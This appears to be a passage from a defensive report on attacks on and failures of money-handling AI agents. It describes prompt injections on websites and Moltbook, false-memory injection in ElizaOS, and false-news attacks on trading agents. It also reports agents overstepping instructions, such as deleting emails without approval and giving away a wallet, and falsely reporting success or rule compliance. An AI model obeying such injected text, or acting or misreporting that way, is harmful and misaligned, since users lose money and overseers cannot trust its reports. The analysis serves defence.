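Nobody has shown that a real agent paid the fee. The attacker's crypto wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the small amount the site requested. The site also accepted cards, and Zscaler does not report whether anyone paid that way. Even a matching payment would not prove that an agent had been fooled, because the site showed human visitors the same demand.

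OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents, claims that the sites caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim. The report's phrase "measurable real-world impact" refers to the results of Zscaler's tests.

Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker chose small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay below agents' spending limits. At $3 each, it would take about 58,000 payments to match the value of the tokens sent through Grok, so the attacker would have to fool many agents. But victims might never notice a $3 software fee among an agent's other expenses.

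Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a website that people use to track their crypto. Its hidden text tells models to recommend the fake as the official site. This could harm a user even if her agent can't make payments, since she might follow its recommendation and connect her wallet. The results depended on what else the models had read:

- When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake.
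- When it supplied other websites but not the real one, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake.
- When it supplied only the fake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

An agent that checks a page against an address already known to be genuine is therefore much harder to fool in this way, even if its model is no better at recognising injected text.

### Attempts on Moltbook and elsewhere

Attackers have also left injected text on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and reply to one another. Aarush Sah, who works for Nvidia, found a community there whose description contained instructions for agents to send ether to a particular wallet, according to Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026). Another user found a community that urged agents to trade without asking for confirmation. Blaze Media does not identify anyone who lost money.

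A forum post can reach thousands of agents at almost no cost, but most of them can't send crypto. Those that can are often experiments, whose owners want to see what an agent will do with broad access. The attacker doesn't need to know which agents have wallets, because those without one will fail to pay.

Particle.news's *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents* describes ten more prompt injections that the security firm Forcepoint found on live websites in April. One tried to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Others tried to delete files or obtain a secret key. A request for $5,000 is more likely than one for $3 to exceed a spending limit or prompt the agent to check with its user. The findings confirm that people are trying to steal money through agents, but they don't show whether any of these attempts succeeded.

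### Fake agents and malicious add-ons

Thieves can also profit from interest in trading agents without hijacking one. HP found a website that offered a trading agent for download between April and June 2026. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the download contained no useful agent and installed malware that replaced the victim's browser wallet with an identical-looking copy. When the victim typed a password into the copy, the attacker received it and could then take the victim's money. The malware targeted seven wallets, including MetaMask and Coinbase Wallet. Pogorelec does not say how many people were victims or how much they lost.

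A real agent can also be dangerous if it contains malicious code. Developers build agents from packages of code written by others, and a malicious package runs with whatever access the agent has. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a code change co-written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus added such a package to a crypto trading agent. The summary links the malware to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and reports that it gave hackers access to users' wallets. Like the OECD's entry on Zscaler's sites, the summary is AI-generated, and it gives no figure for any losses.

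In both attacks, the malware takes the password or key and the thief makes the transfer himself. Neither attack has to manipulate the model running the trading agent, so even a model that perfectly resisted injected text would not prevent them. Checking who made an agent and what it contains would do more good in these cases than training its model. Using an exchange key that can't withdraw money would also limit the damage if a thief copied it.

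### False memories in ElizaOS

Researchers have shown that an attacker can also plant an instruction long before the agent uses it. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes attacks on ElizaOS, open-source software for building agents that can handle crypto and talk to people on several social networks. ElizaOS saves conversations and completed transactions, and adds relevant records to the model's input with each new request. Its defences stopped simple attempts to inject a payment order, but the agent treated its saved records as reliable.

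The attacker exploits this trust by sending a message that contains a false history written in the format of saved records. The message surrounds the false history with harmless conversation and ends with an ordinary question. In one demonstration, the agent answered a question about flowers and appeared to ignore everything else. But ElizaOS had saved the whole message, so the model later received the false history as part of its memory.

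An attack can harm a user who never interacted with the attacker. In ElizaOS, agents on different networks shared the same memory, so text planted through the chat service Discord could affect a user on X. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), a later paper on agents that browse the web, attributes this to a shared conversation history that the software automatically retrieves for other users. An attacker's earlier message could therefore influence what the agent did with another user's money, even when that user made a normal request.

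An approval step would help only if it showed the user the actual recipient and amount. The user could not detect the attack by reading her own conversation, because nothing in it would be wrong. Developers can reduce the risk by giving each user a separate memory and reading past payments from the blockchain instead of saved chat. The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not that anyone has used it to steal money.

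### False news without an injected instruction

A trading agent can lose money even when it follows only its user's instructions. Suppose Helen tells her agent to sell a stock if the company's chief executive is arrested, and someone publishes a false report of an arrest. The agent reads the report and sells. Neither an instruction hierarchy nor a classifier that looks for hidden commands would stop the sale, because the report contains no commands to the agent.

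*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) compared false news with injected instructions as ways to attack a trading agent. The agent made 10,000 decisions on 15 real stocks, using past market data and no real money. It was given invented reports of events, such as the overnight arrest of a chief executive, with effects based on published studies of how much real events move share prices. The false news succeeded in 62% of cases on average, compared with 14% for injected instructions. Testing only for prompt injection would therefore have made the agent look safer than it was.

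The false reports worked mainly because they contained signs of credibility that real news also has, which makes them hard to filter. In the extreme case, where a forged report is indistinguishable from a genuine one, a filter that checks only the text would block both equally often. Blocking 5% of each would reduce a 62% attack success rate only to about 59%. A stricter filter would stop more forgeries but also hide more of the news that Helen wants her agent to use.

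For this reason, the researchers want developers to report both how many attacks get past a defence and how much real news it blocks. They also recommend checking where news came from and limiting the size of trades. An agent could look for the announcement on the company's own site or wait for a second news agency to confirm it. But if the news is true, the price may move before the agent trades. Checking the source fails if an attacker has taken over a genuine publisher's account.

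CaMeL would not solve this problem either. Helen wants the news to affect her trades, so false news can still affect them within the limits her policy sets.

People also trade on false reports. *Fake News, Real Crashes* involved no human traders, so it does not show that an agent is easier to fool than Helen. But agents can act within seconds, and those that share a model could all make the same mistake before anyone publishes a correction.

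### False prices, positions and tool results

Trading agents rely on more than news. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) interfered with four parts of these agents: the market information they receive, how they form a strategy, their record of what they own, and how they place orders. The researchers tested both agents that adapt their approach as they go and agents that follow a set procedure. Every agent started from the same conditions and traded on the same stock market data, so differences in results came from the agent and the interference.

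Both types of agent were vulnerable. Small changes to one part of an agent spread through its later decisions. The agents put too much money into a few stocks, took on far too much risk, and suffered large portfolio losses.

A false record of holdings can make an agent keep buying a stock its user already owns. Suppose Helen wants to hold $1,000 of a stock, and her agent checks every day whether she does. If the record always shows that she owns none, the agent will buy another $1,000 each day, and after five days her whole $5,000 account will be in that stock. If the stock then falls by 40%, she loses $2,000 instead of the $400 she would have lost on $1,000. Each order looks reasonable given the record, and none is unusually large.

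An attacker usually needs more access to change these records than to publish a false article. He might have to break into the agent's software or control a service that supplies its data. But a programming error could cause the same losses, so developers have reason to protect against false data even if they think an attack is unlikely. The broker's software could compare the agent's record with the real account before accepting an order. This would stop the repeated purchases in Helen's case without needing to detect an attack.

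*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on security failures in trading systems built by academics, cites early research on how false information spreads among agents that trade together. This research covers manipulated headlines, automatically generated misinformation and misleading signals that pass from one agent to another. If one agent reads the news and another places the orders, the second may receive only a confident summary that doesn't mention how doubtful the source was.

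### Regulated brokerage accounts

None of these sources reports a confirmed hijack of an agent operating a regulated brokerage account. The thefts at Bankr involved crypto wallets, and the stock-trading experiments used simulated accounts.

This is only weak evidence that brokerage agents are safe. Robinhood opened its accounts to outside agents in late May 2026, so attackers have had little time to study them. A hijack would also be harder to spot because stock trades are private, whereas anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain. If a planted article made a customer's agent buy a bad stock, the customer might never suspect an attack.

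Stealing from these accounts is also harder. Robinhood's agents can't transfer crypto to a stranger, so an attacker would have to profit from the agents' trades, for example by buying an obscure stock and getting many agents to push up its price. Suppose 150,000 agents, each with $1,000 to spend, read a planted article that hijacked 0.2% of them. Those 300 agents would place $300,000 of orders, which could be enough to move the price of a stock that few people trade. But the attacker would have to sell his shares through a broker that knew his name, which would leave a trail for investigators.

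A broker could watch for many agents suddenly buying the same little-traded stock. If customers had connected their own agents, the broker would have more trouble finding out why, because the article and the model's response would be on systems it can't see.

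## How agents go wrong without an attacker

In February 2026, one agent gave away crypto with a market value of about $441,000, and another deleted more than 200 of its user's emails. The people running the agents blamed lost context, and no evidence of an attack has emerged in either case. Such errors are probably more common than hijacks, because an agent can make a mistake in any task but encounters injected text in only a few. Nobody has shown whether errors or hijacks do users more harm overall.

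### Five causes of unintended actions

Most unintended actions have one of these causes:

- **An ambiguous request.** The user's words have more than one reasonable meaning, and the agent picks the wrong one.
- **A misread screen or number.** The agent taps the wrong button, or mistakes a total for a price.
- **Lost context.** The agent no longer has an instruction or a fact that it had earlier.
- **A repeated action.** A service doesn't reply clearly, so the agent tries again although the first attempt worked.
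- **Going beyond the request.** The agent takes a step the user never asked for, often because the step seems useful.

Google warns that Gemini's screen automation can tap the wrong thing, order the wrong quantity, make purchases the user didn't approve, and falsely report success. It can also forget an item or prompt the user to take over a step it can normally do itself. A false report of success is harmless if the user checks. An agent can also wrongly report that an order failed, and a user who then repeats the request may end up with two orders.

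Google does not say how often any of this happens. It advises people not to use the feature for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information, and calls monitoring the most important protection.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw. He gave it an X account, the ability to trade and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a crypto token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

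On 22 February, a man asked the agent for 4 SOL, then worth about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. It sent him every token it had. In a post that HodlFM reproduces, the agent valued the gift at a quarter of a million dollars. SolanaFloor puts the market value at about $441,000, but reports that the man sold the tokens within fifteen minutes for only around $40,000. The larger figures are the number of tokens times a price that few buyers were willing to pay.

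The best technical explanation comes from Pash himself, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

1. A tool name in the conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, so the company supplying the model rejected every further request.
2. Pash had to start a new session. The agent kept its files but lost the conversation, which held the only record that it already owned 52 million tokens.
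3. He told it to read its old conversations. It relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but not what was in its wallet.
4. It bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it.

At the price implied by Pash's figures, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens. The agent's balance was about 1,500 times that, too large to be the purchase alone. Checking the balance before buying as well as afterwards would have exposed the mistake.

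An X user called Branch suggested a decimal error instead. This is possible, since a thousandth of the tokens would have been worth about $450. But Pash's explanation accounts for the agent sending its whole balance, which a decimal error would have matched only by coincidence. Boston 25 News attributes the transfer to a misread instruction. That fits Pash's account less well, because in his version the agent understood the request but was wrong about what its wallet held.

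Pash's article includes no logs, so outsiders can't check what the agent read or how it chose the amount. The agent's post is no more reliable, since it claims the agent meant to send four dollars, not 4 SOL. Pash says he found no prompt injection. The beggar may have lied about his uncle, but he asked for $320, and nobody has shown that his message made the agent send more.

### The deleted inbox

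According to TechBriefly (2026), Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

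According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary. If the summary includes the task of clearing the inbox but leaves out the instruction to wait for permission, the model can go ahead without asking. A larger inbox fills the conversation sooner, which may be why the problem did not appear with the test inbox.

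Several outlets covered the story, but they all rely on Yue's own posts, so their agreement adds little evidence. Their accounts also differ slightly on the result. The AI Incident Database's headline says only that the agent "tried to delete" her emails.

An agent can also keep following an instruction that no longer applies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions based on strategy text that had been deleted from its settings, and was still citing that text three weeks later.

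### Harmless requests in tests

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request was harmless but carrying it out could do harm. They ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if the agent caused the harm in at least one run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 48.0%. Most of the other agents failed more than 90%.

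These figures overstate the risk from agents' own errors, because many of the tasks contain a deliberate trap. The table separates those tasks from the rest, using the paper's results for its 12 categories.

| Source of the harm | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, misleading pop-ups, dangerous or illegal websites | 159 | 82.4% | 54.7% |
| Malware and malicious code | 45 | 57.8% | 40.0% |
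| Other harm, such as leaked data, damaged systems or forged documents | 96 | 64.6% | 40.6% |

Only the last row comes close to a test without an attacker, and even there some tasks don't involve an unintended action. In the harassment tasks, for example, an agent that forwards an abusive message may be doing what the user asked. The 25 tasks on leaked data are more relevant. In one, the user asks the agent to send someone a document that contains confidential passwords. Sonnet failed 23 of the 25 and Opus failed 11.

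The two Claude models usually refused at the first step or not at all, even when later screens showed a problem. Breaking a request into small steps made harm more likely. In 43 tasks that Sonnet had earlier refused, it did harm in 27.9% when given the original request and in 79.1% when given only a list of steps. A step such as typing a username looks harmless without the request it serves. Phone agents often divide requests in the same way.

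The tasks were written to be dangerous, so the failure rates don't show how often agents do harm in everyday use. Both Claude models also now have successors. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) also searched for failures deliberately. It used software to reword requests for 66 ordinary desktop tasks until agents misbehaved, which produced 117 harmless-looking requests that people confirmed could cause harm. The results show that such requests exist, but not how many users would phrase a request that way.

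### Wrong taps on a phone

An agent is more likely to tap the wrong button on a phone than on a computer because the screen is small and the buttons are close together. A tap meant for "Cancel" may confirm a payment instead. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety check for phone agents and a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks to test it. The harmful tasks cover malicious requests, injected text and the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient or silently changing a setting. The published results combine all three, so they don't show how often agents made mistakes on their own.

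CORA uses a second model to score the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead. For the rest, a third model decides whether to stop, try again or ask the user. Feng and colleagues set the threshold using actions already known to be harmful or safe. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies:

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (all example actions + 1) ≤ risk budget

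With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the check may let through up to nine harmful actions from the examples. If future actions resemble the examples, on average at most 1% of the actions the agent proposes will be both harmful and carried out. Because this is a share of all proposed actions, a check that blocks half of them could still allow an average of up to 2% of the actions carried out to be harmful. If an agent proposes 20 actions per task, the limit allows an average of up to one harmful action in every five tasks.

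CORA handled 79.8% of the harmful tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without the check. It rarely interfered with harmless tasks, intervening unnecessarily in only 0.42% of cases. CORA was much better at judging when to step in, but its rate of harmful actions, the main measure of harm, was slightly higher than AutoGLM's, at 4.37% compared with 3.58%.

### Trading agents that misread rules and numbers

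Orders based on rules or holdings that don't exist are clearer errors than losing trades, since the user may have wanted the agent to risk a loss. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the company that ran a crypto trading contest, describes how 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days. In tests before the launch, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with rules that nobody had given them. Rewording the instructions reduced this to 3%.

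The agents also treated loose guidance as strict targets. When the instructions allowed them to put "up to 33%" of their money into a token, some treated 33% as the correct amount and kept trading to get back to it, paying a 2.3% fee each time. Problems continued in the live contest, where Barton and colleagues found invented claims behind 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later, though users may still have wanted some of those trades.

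More recent models make similar mistakes. *ReguSim* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a simulated exchange. In one case, an agent noted that a stock had risen past its daily limit, placed an order above that limit anyway, and claimed that the order followed every rule. The exchange rejected the order. In the reported comparisons, 8.0% to 11.8% of orders broke a financial rule. In *LiveMACE* (2026), an agent wrote that two holdings had grown too large, although its portfolio did not show this. An agent that misreads its portfolio in this way could sell shares to fix a problem that doesn't exist, even if it follows its instructions perfectly from then on.

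Other results are more reassuring. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) followed 2,627 positions opened by agents with preset controls. By value, 97.5% of the losses stayed within the limits declared in advance, and 23 of 24 runs kept to the maximum position size. However, an order can satisfy every rule and still not be what the user asked for.

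Asking the user about unclear orders is not enough to prevent mistakes, because a model asks only when it notices that something is missing. Helen's request can seem complete to an agent that has misunderstood it. Five models, now very old, showed this problem in *Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They always asked a follow-up question when an order lacked essential details, but they converted only 5% to 10% of orders into a fully correct form and often confused an order to trade immediately with one to trade only at a certain price.

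### Selling half of Helen's largest holding

Suppose Helen has $5,000 in her account. Her largest holding is 40 shares at $50 each, worth $2,000, and her next largest is worth $1,200. She tells her agent to "sell half my largest holding", meaning 20 shares. The table shows how the agent could get this wrong, and whether a unique order identifier would help in each case.

| What the agent does | Total sold | Does an identifier prevent the error? |
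|---|---|---|
| Sells 20 shares once, as Helen wanted | $1,000 | There is no error |
| Tries to raise half the account's value, $2,500, and sells the whole holding | $2,000 | No |
| Sells 20 shares, gets no reply and sends the same order again | $2,000 | Yes |
| Sells 20 shares, gets no reply and starts the request again from her current positions | $1,600 | Only if the agent reuses the identifier |

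In the last case, the first sale has left $1,000 in the original holding, so the $1,200 holding is now the largest. The agent sells half of that too, which is $600 of a stock Helen never mentioned.

After a timeout, when the broker's reply to an order doesn't arrive in time, the agent can't tell whether the order never arrived, the broker filled it but the reply got lost, or the order is still on its way. To retry safely in all three cases, the agent's software creates an identifier before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The broker fills only one order per identifier and answers any repeat with the original result. It can reject a repeat that has the same identifier but different details.

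The identifier doesn't stop the agent from misreading an instruction. If the agent thinks Helen wants to sell all 40 shares, the broker will still sell all 40. She can buy back the 20 she meant to keep, but that will cost her an extra $30 if the price has risen by 3%.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

An agent could also check Helen's order history before trying again. Li (2026) tested this approach in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models nearly always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs.

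A better model can't fully solve this. If an order is missing from the order history, the agent can't tell whether it was lost or is late. An agent that always resends lost orders will therefore sometimes resend a late one. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

When every service accepted identifiers, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because agents left the identifier out of the first attempt or changed it for the second. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct identifier in either 39 or 10 of 40 decisions, depending on how the test described a second, unnecessary identifier. The larger models Sol and Terra were right every time. Having ordinary software attach the identifier is safer than relying on the model to remember it.

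That software also needs a sensible rule for creating identifiers. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses identifiers calculated from the agent, the type of action, its details and the time period. If Helen deliberately placed two identical orders within one period, the broker would ignore the second. If the software recalculated the identifier for a retry in the next period, the broker would fill the order twice. The software can avoid both problems by creating a random identifier for each new request and storing it until the broker replies.

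Li introduced these faults deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often duplicates happen in practice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which suggests that users may not hear about duplicates.

### Why permissions help and injection defences do not

Injection defences look for text planted by an attacker, but these errors can occur without it. An instruction hierarchy, for example, would only make the model prioritise Helen's instructions, which it is already trying to follow.

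Permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of why it does it. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had blocked transfers above $500, the agent could not have given everything away in one transfer. If Yue's agent had only been able to read her emails, it could not have deleted them after losing her instruction. In Barton and colleagues' contest, agents could swap tokens but not withdraw them, so none could have given them away as Lobstar Wilde did. A limit helps less when the wrong action is no larger than the right one. For example, if Helen's agent may sell $1,000 of shares a day, it can still sell $1,000 of the wrong stock.

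Telling the model to be careful is a poor safeguard. According to Boston 25 News, Lobstar Wilde's instructions included "make no mistakes". In their later study, Barton and colleagues asked agents trading with borrowed money to state how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. Agents that stated this figure took the same risks as before. The exchange closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that did not state it. Agents planning aggressive trades were likely more inclined to state the figure, so stating it probably did not cause the extra closures.

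### What data would show which risk is larger

Incident databases can't show how often agents go wrong without an attacker. The OECD's database classes the Yue case as a malfunction (*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026), but it collects cases from the press, and reporters prefer a famous victim or a funny story. Yue works on AI safety, and Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers. An ordinary customer whose agent bought the wrong shares would probably complain to the broker and never appear in the database. Research on trading agents doesn't provide the missing figures either, since most evidence on how they place orders comes from historical data or dry runs, according to *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), a survey of the field.

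To compare the harm from mistakes and attacks, brokers and phone makers would need to report how many tasks their agents attempted, how many ended in an unwanted action, what caused each one and how much money was lost. Both frequency and cost matter. Suppose that in a million tasks, agents make 1,000 mistakes costing $20 each and attackers hijack 10 agents for $2,000 each. Mistakes would be 100 times as common as hijackings, but each would cost users $20,000 in total. A single loss the size of Lobstar Wilde's would exceed both totals, so the data would have to cover many millions of tasks.

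To find out why an agent went wrong, investigators need the user's request, everything the agent read, the action it took and the result. Barton and colleagues kept these records for every decision in their contest, so they could tell model errors from contradictory user instructions. Investigators could also use such records to find injected text that the user never saw. Robinhood already promises to compare requests with actions when a customer disputes a trade, and it could publish how often the two differ and why.

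Looking only at disputes would miss any error the customer didn't notice, including most of the duplicates in Li's tests if users believed what the agent told them. Companies should also review a random sample of tasks that nobody complained about. They would have to repeat the exercise regularly, because attackers will become more interested in trading agents as the accounts those agents control grow, while the rate of ordinary mistakes depends mainly on the agents and how people use them.

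## Whether approvals and limits stop bad actions

An approval stops a bad action only if the user recognises it as bad, and in experiments most people don't. A limit enforced by software works even when nobody is paying attention, but only against the actions it covers. Users therefore need to know how often people catch dangerous requests and which bad actions the limits still allow.

### How closely people read approval requests

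Phone users had trouble with permission requests long before agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) warns that people often grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them. The Android screens appeared once per app, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day.

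The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. A plan describes the whole job, so it probably gives them more to judge than a single command does.

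To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Helen would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

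People also rarely notice that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use compromised agents for realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or managing email. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid too little attention to the content. Many participants trusted an agent more after seeing a security warning, apparently because they took it as a sign of openness. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be quick to check.

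Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects, partly because they ran only generic checks. Better interfaces don't necessarily fix this. According to Hossain and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

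Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Hossain and colleagues had participants do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's screen-operating agent, on interfaces designed to manipulate users. They report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. None of these experiments tested approvals on a phone or in a brokerage account, where users might be more careful because their own money is at stake.

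### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's alternative has another model review each risky action. This reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had caught.

The reviewer did less well when Claude went beyond a real user's request. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 such actions collected inside the company. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a piece of work does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic warns that the reviewer should not replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

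A reviewer can also stop injected instructions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 19.03% of runs with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer on. The recent Claude models failed in only 0.09% of runs without it, so the reviewer could lower their failure rate only slightly. The attacks were also static, because the testers had optimised them against an older Claude model.

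A broker could review trades in the same way, but if Helen uses another company's agent, the broker sees only the order. Its reviewer could notice that the order is unusual for her, but not that it contradicts her request.

### What an approval has to show

Suppose Helen's agent wants to spend $3,000 on an obscure stock after reading a planted article. A message that says only "Approve this trade?" gives her almost nothing to judge. An informative request would show the following:

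- **The exact action:** buy 600 shares of a named company at no more than $5 each.
- **The amount:** $3,000, which is 60% of the account.
- **The recipient:** for a payment or message, the actual account or address that would receive it.
- **The source of the idea:** Helen asked the agent to reduce her largest holding, and the suggestion to buy this stock came from an article.

The last item matters because an action can look harmless on its own. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains the invoices the user wanted to keep private.

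Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four groups of 20, and each person judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
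| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved clearly fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The further benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new display also didn't help when the danger depended on several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the new display.

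Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most users would see. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and Helen decided as the best group did, she would have about a three-in-four chance of stopping it, but she would also reject about 142 of the 999 legitimate ones. Reviewing 50 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take her almost half an hour. She would probably start approving faster, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

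The agent should not write the description that the user approves, because a hijacked agent can present the attacker's purchase as the trade Helen wanted. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also repeat its own mistake in the description. Lobstar Wilde, for example, would probably have described its gift as about $300 of tokens. Software outside the model should write the description instead, using details from the order and the records of the broker or wallet. Otherwise users may not know what they are approving, as in the notification attack on Gemini.

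Hossain and colleagues' display uses a separate recorder that logs what the agent does. Anthropic applies the same principle to its automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far. Without it, however, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found a name in a real record or made it up.

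The approval must also apply only to the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes the recipient or amount after Helen agrees, the software should ask her again.

### Enforced limits and advisory limits

A limit is enforced if software outside the model applies it. If Helen's broker rejects every order above $500, no such order goes through, whatever the agent has read or misunderstood. If she only writes "never spend more than $500" in her instructions to the agent, the limit is advisory, because the model has to remember the rule, apply it correctly and give it priority over any injected text.

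Telling an agent to watch for hazards reduces harmful actions but does not eliminate them. *SEAM* (2026) added one sentence telling a computer-operating agent to check the screen for anything that would make its next action unsafe. The rate of harmful actions fell from 77.6% to 55.5% when the model did not reason first, and from 50.0% to 28.3% when it did. The agent also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks. When the user named the specific hazard, the rates fell to 7.4% without reasoning and 2.1% with it. A specific warning is therefore worth giving, but users often can't predict the hazard, and even 2.1% is too high for a limit meant to protect someone's savings.

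Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. Twelve enforced the rules through ordinary software or by asking the user. Others left enforcement to another AI model or relied on the agent to comply. None of the 21 fully combined low effort for the user with precise rules and predictable enforcement. The five commercial agents they tried mostly either asked the user very often or left decisions to an AI reviewer that the user could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

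Users can add some enforced limits without waiting for their broker by using a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and a service and checks each tool call. *Robinhood Agentic Trading*, a June 2026 page from the gateway seller PolicyLayer, lists 12 tools on Robinhood's server, eight of them read-only, and recommends blocking orders that lack human approval. PolicyLayer has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, and it describes agents as having "no spend caps" although the customer's deposit already limits what they can spend.

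### What each kind of limit stops

Each limit works against some attacks and errors but not others.

| Limit | A bad action it stops | A bad action it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | A planted request for $5,000 when the cap is $500 | A fake $3 software licence |
| List of permitted recipients | A transfer to a thief's wallet | An overpriced purchase from a permitted shop |
| Rate limit | Dozens of repeat orders after a broker fails to reply | One large mistaken order |
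| Delay before the action takes effect | A transfer the user notices and cancels in time | A transfer the user never checks |
| Read-only access | Deleting emails after losing an instruction | Revealing those emails through another app |
| Revocation | The next bad trade | A trade that has already gone through |

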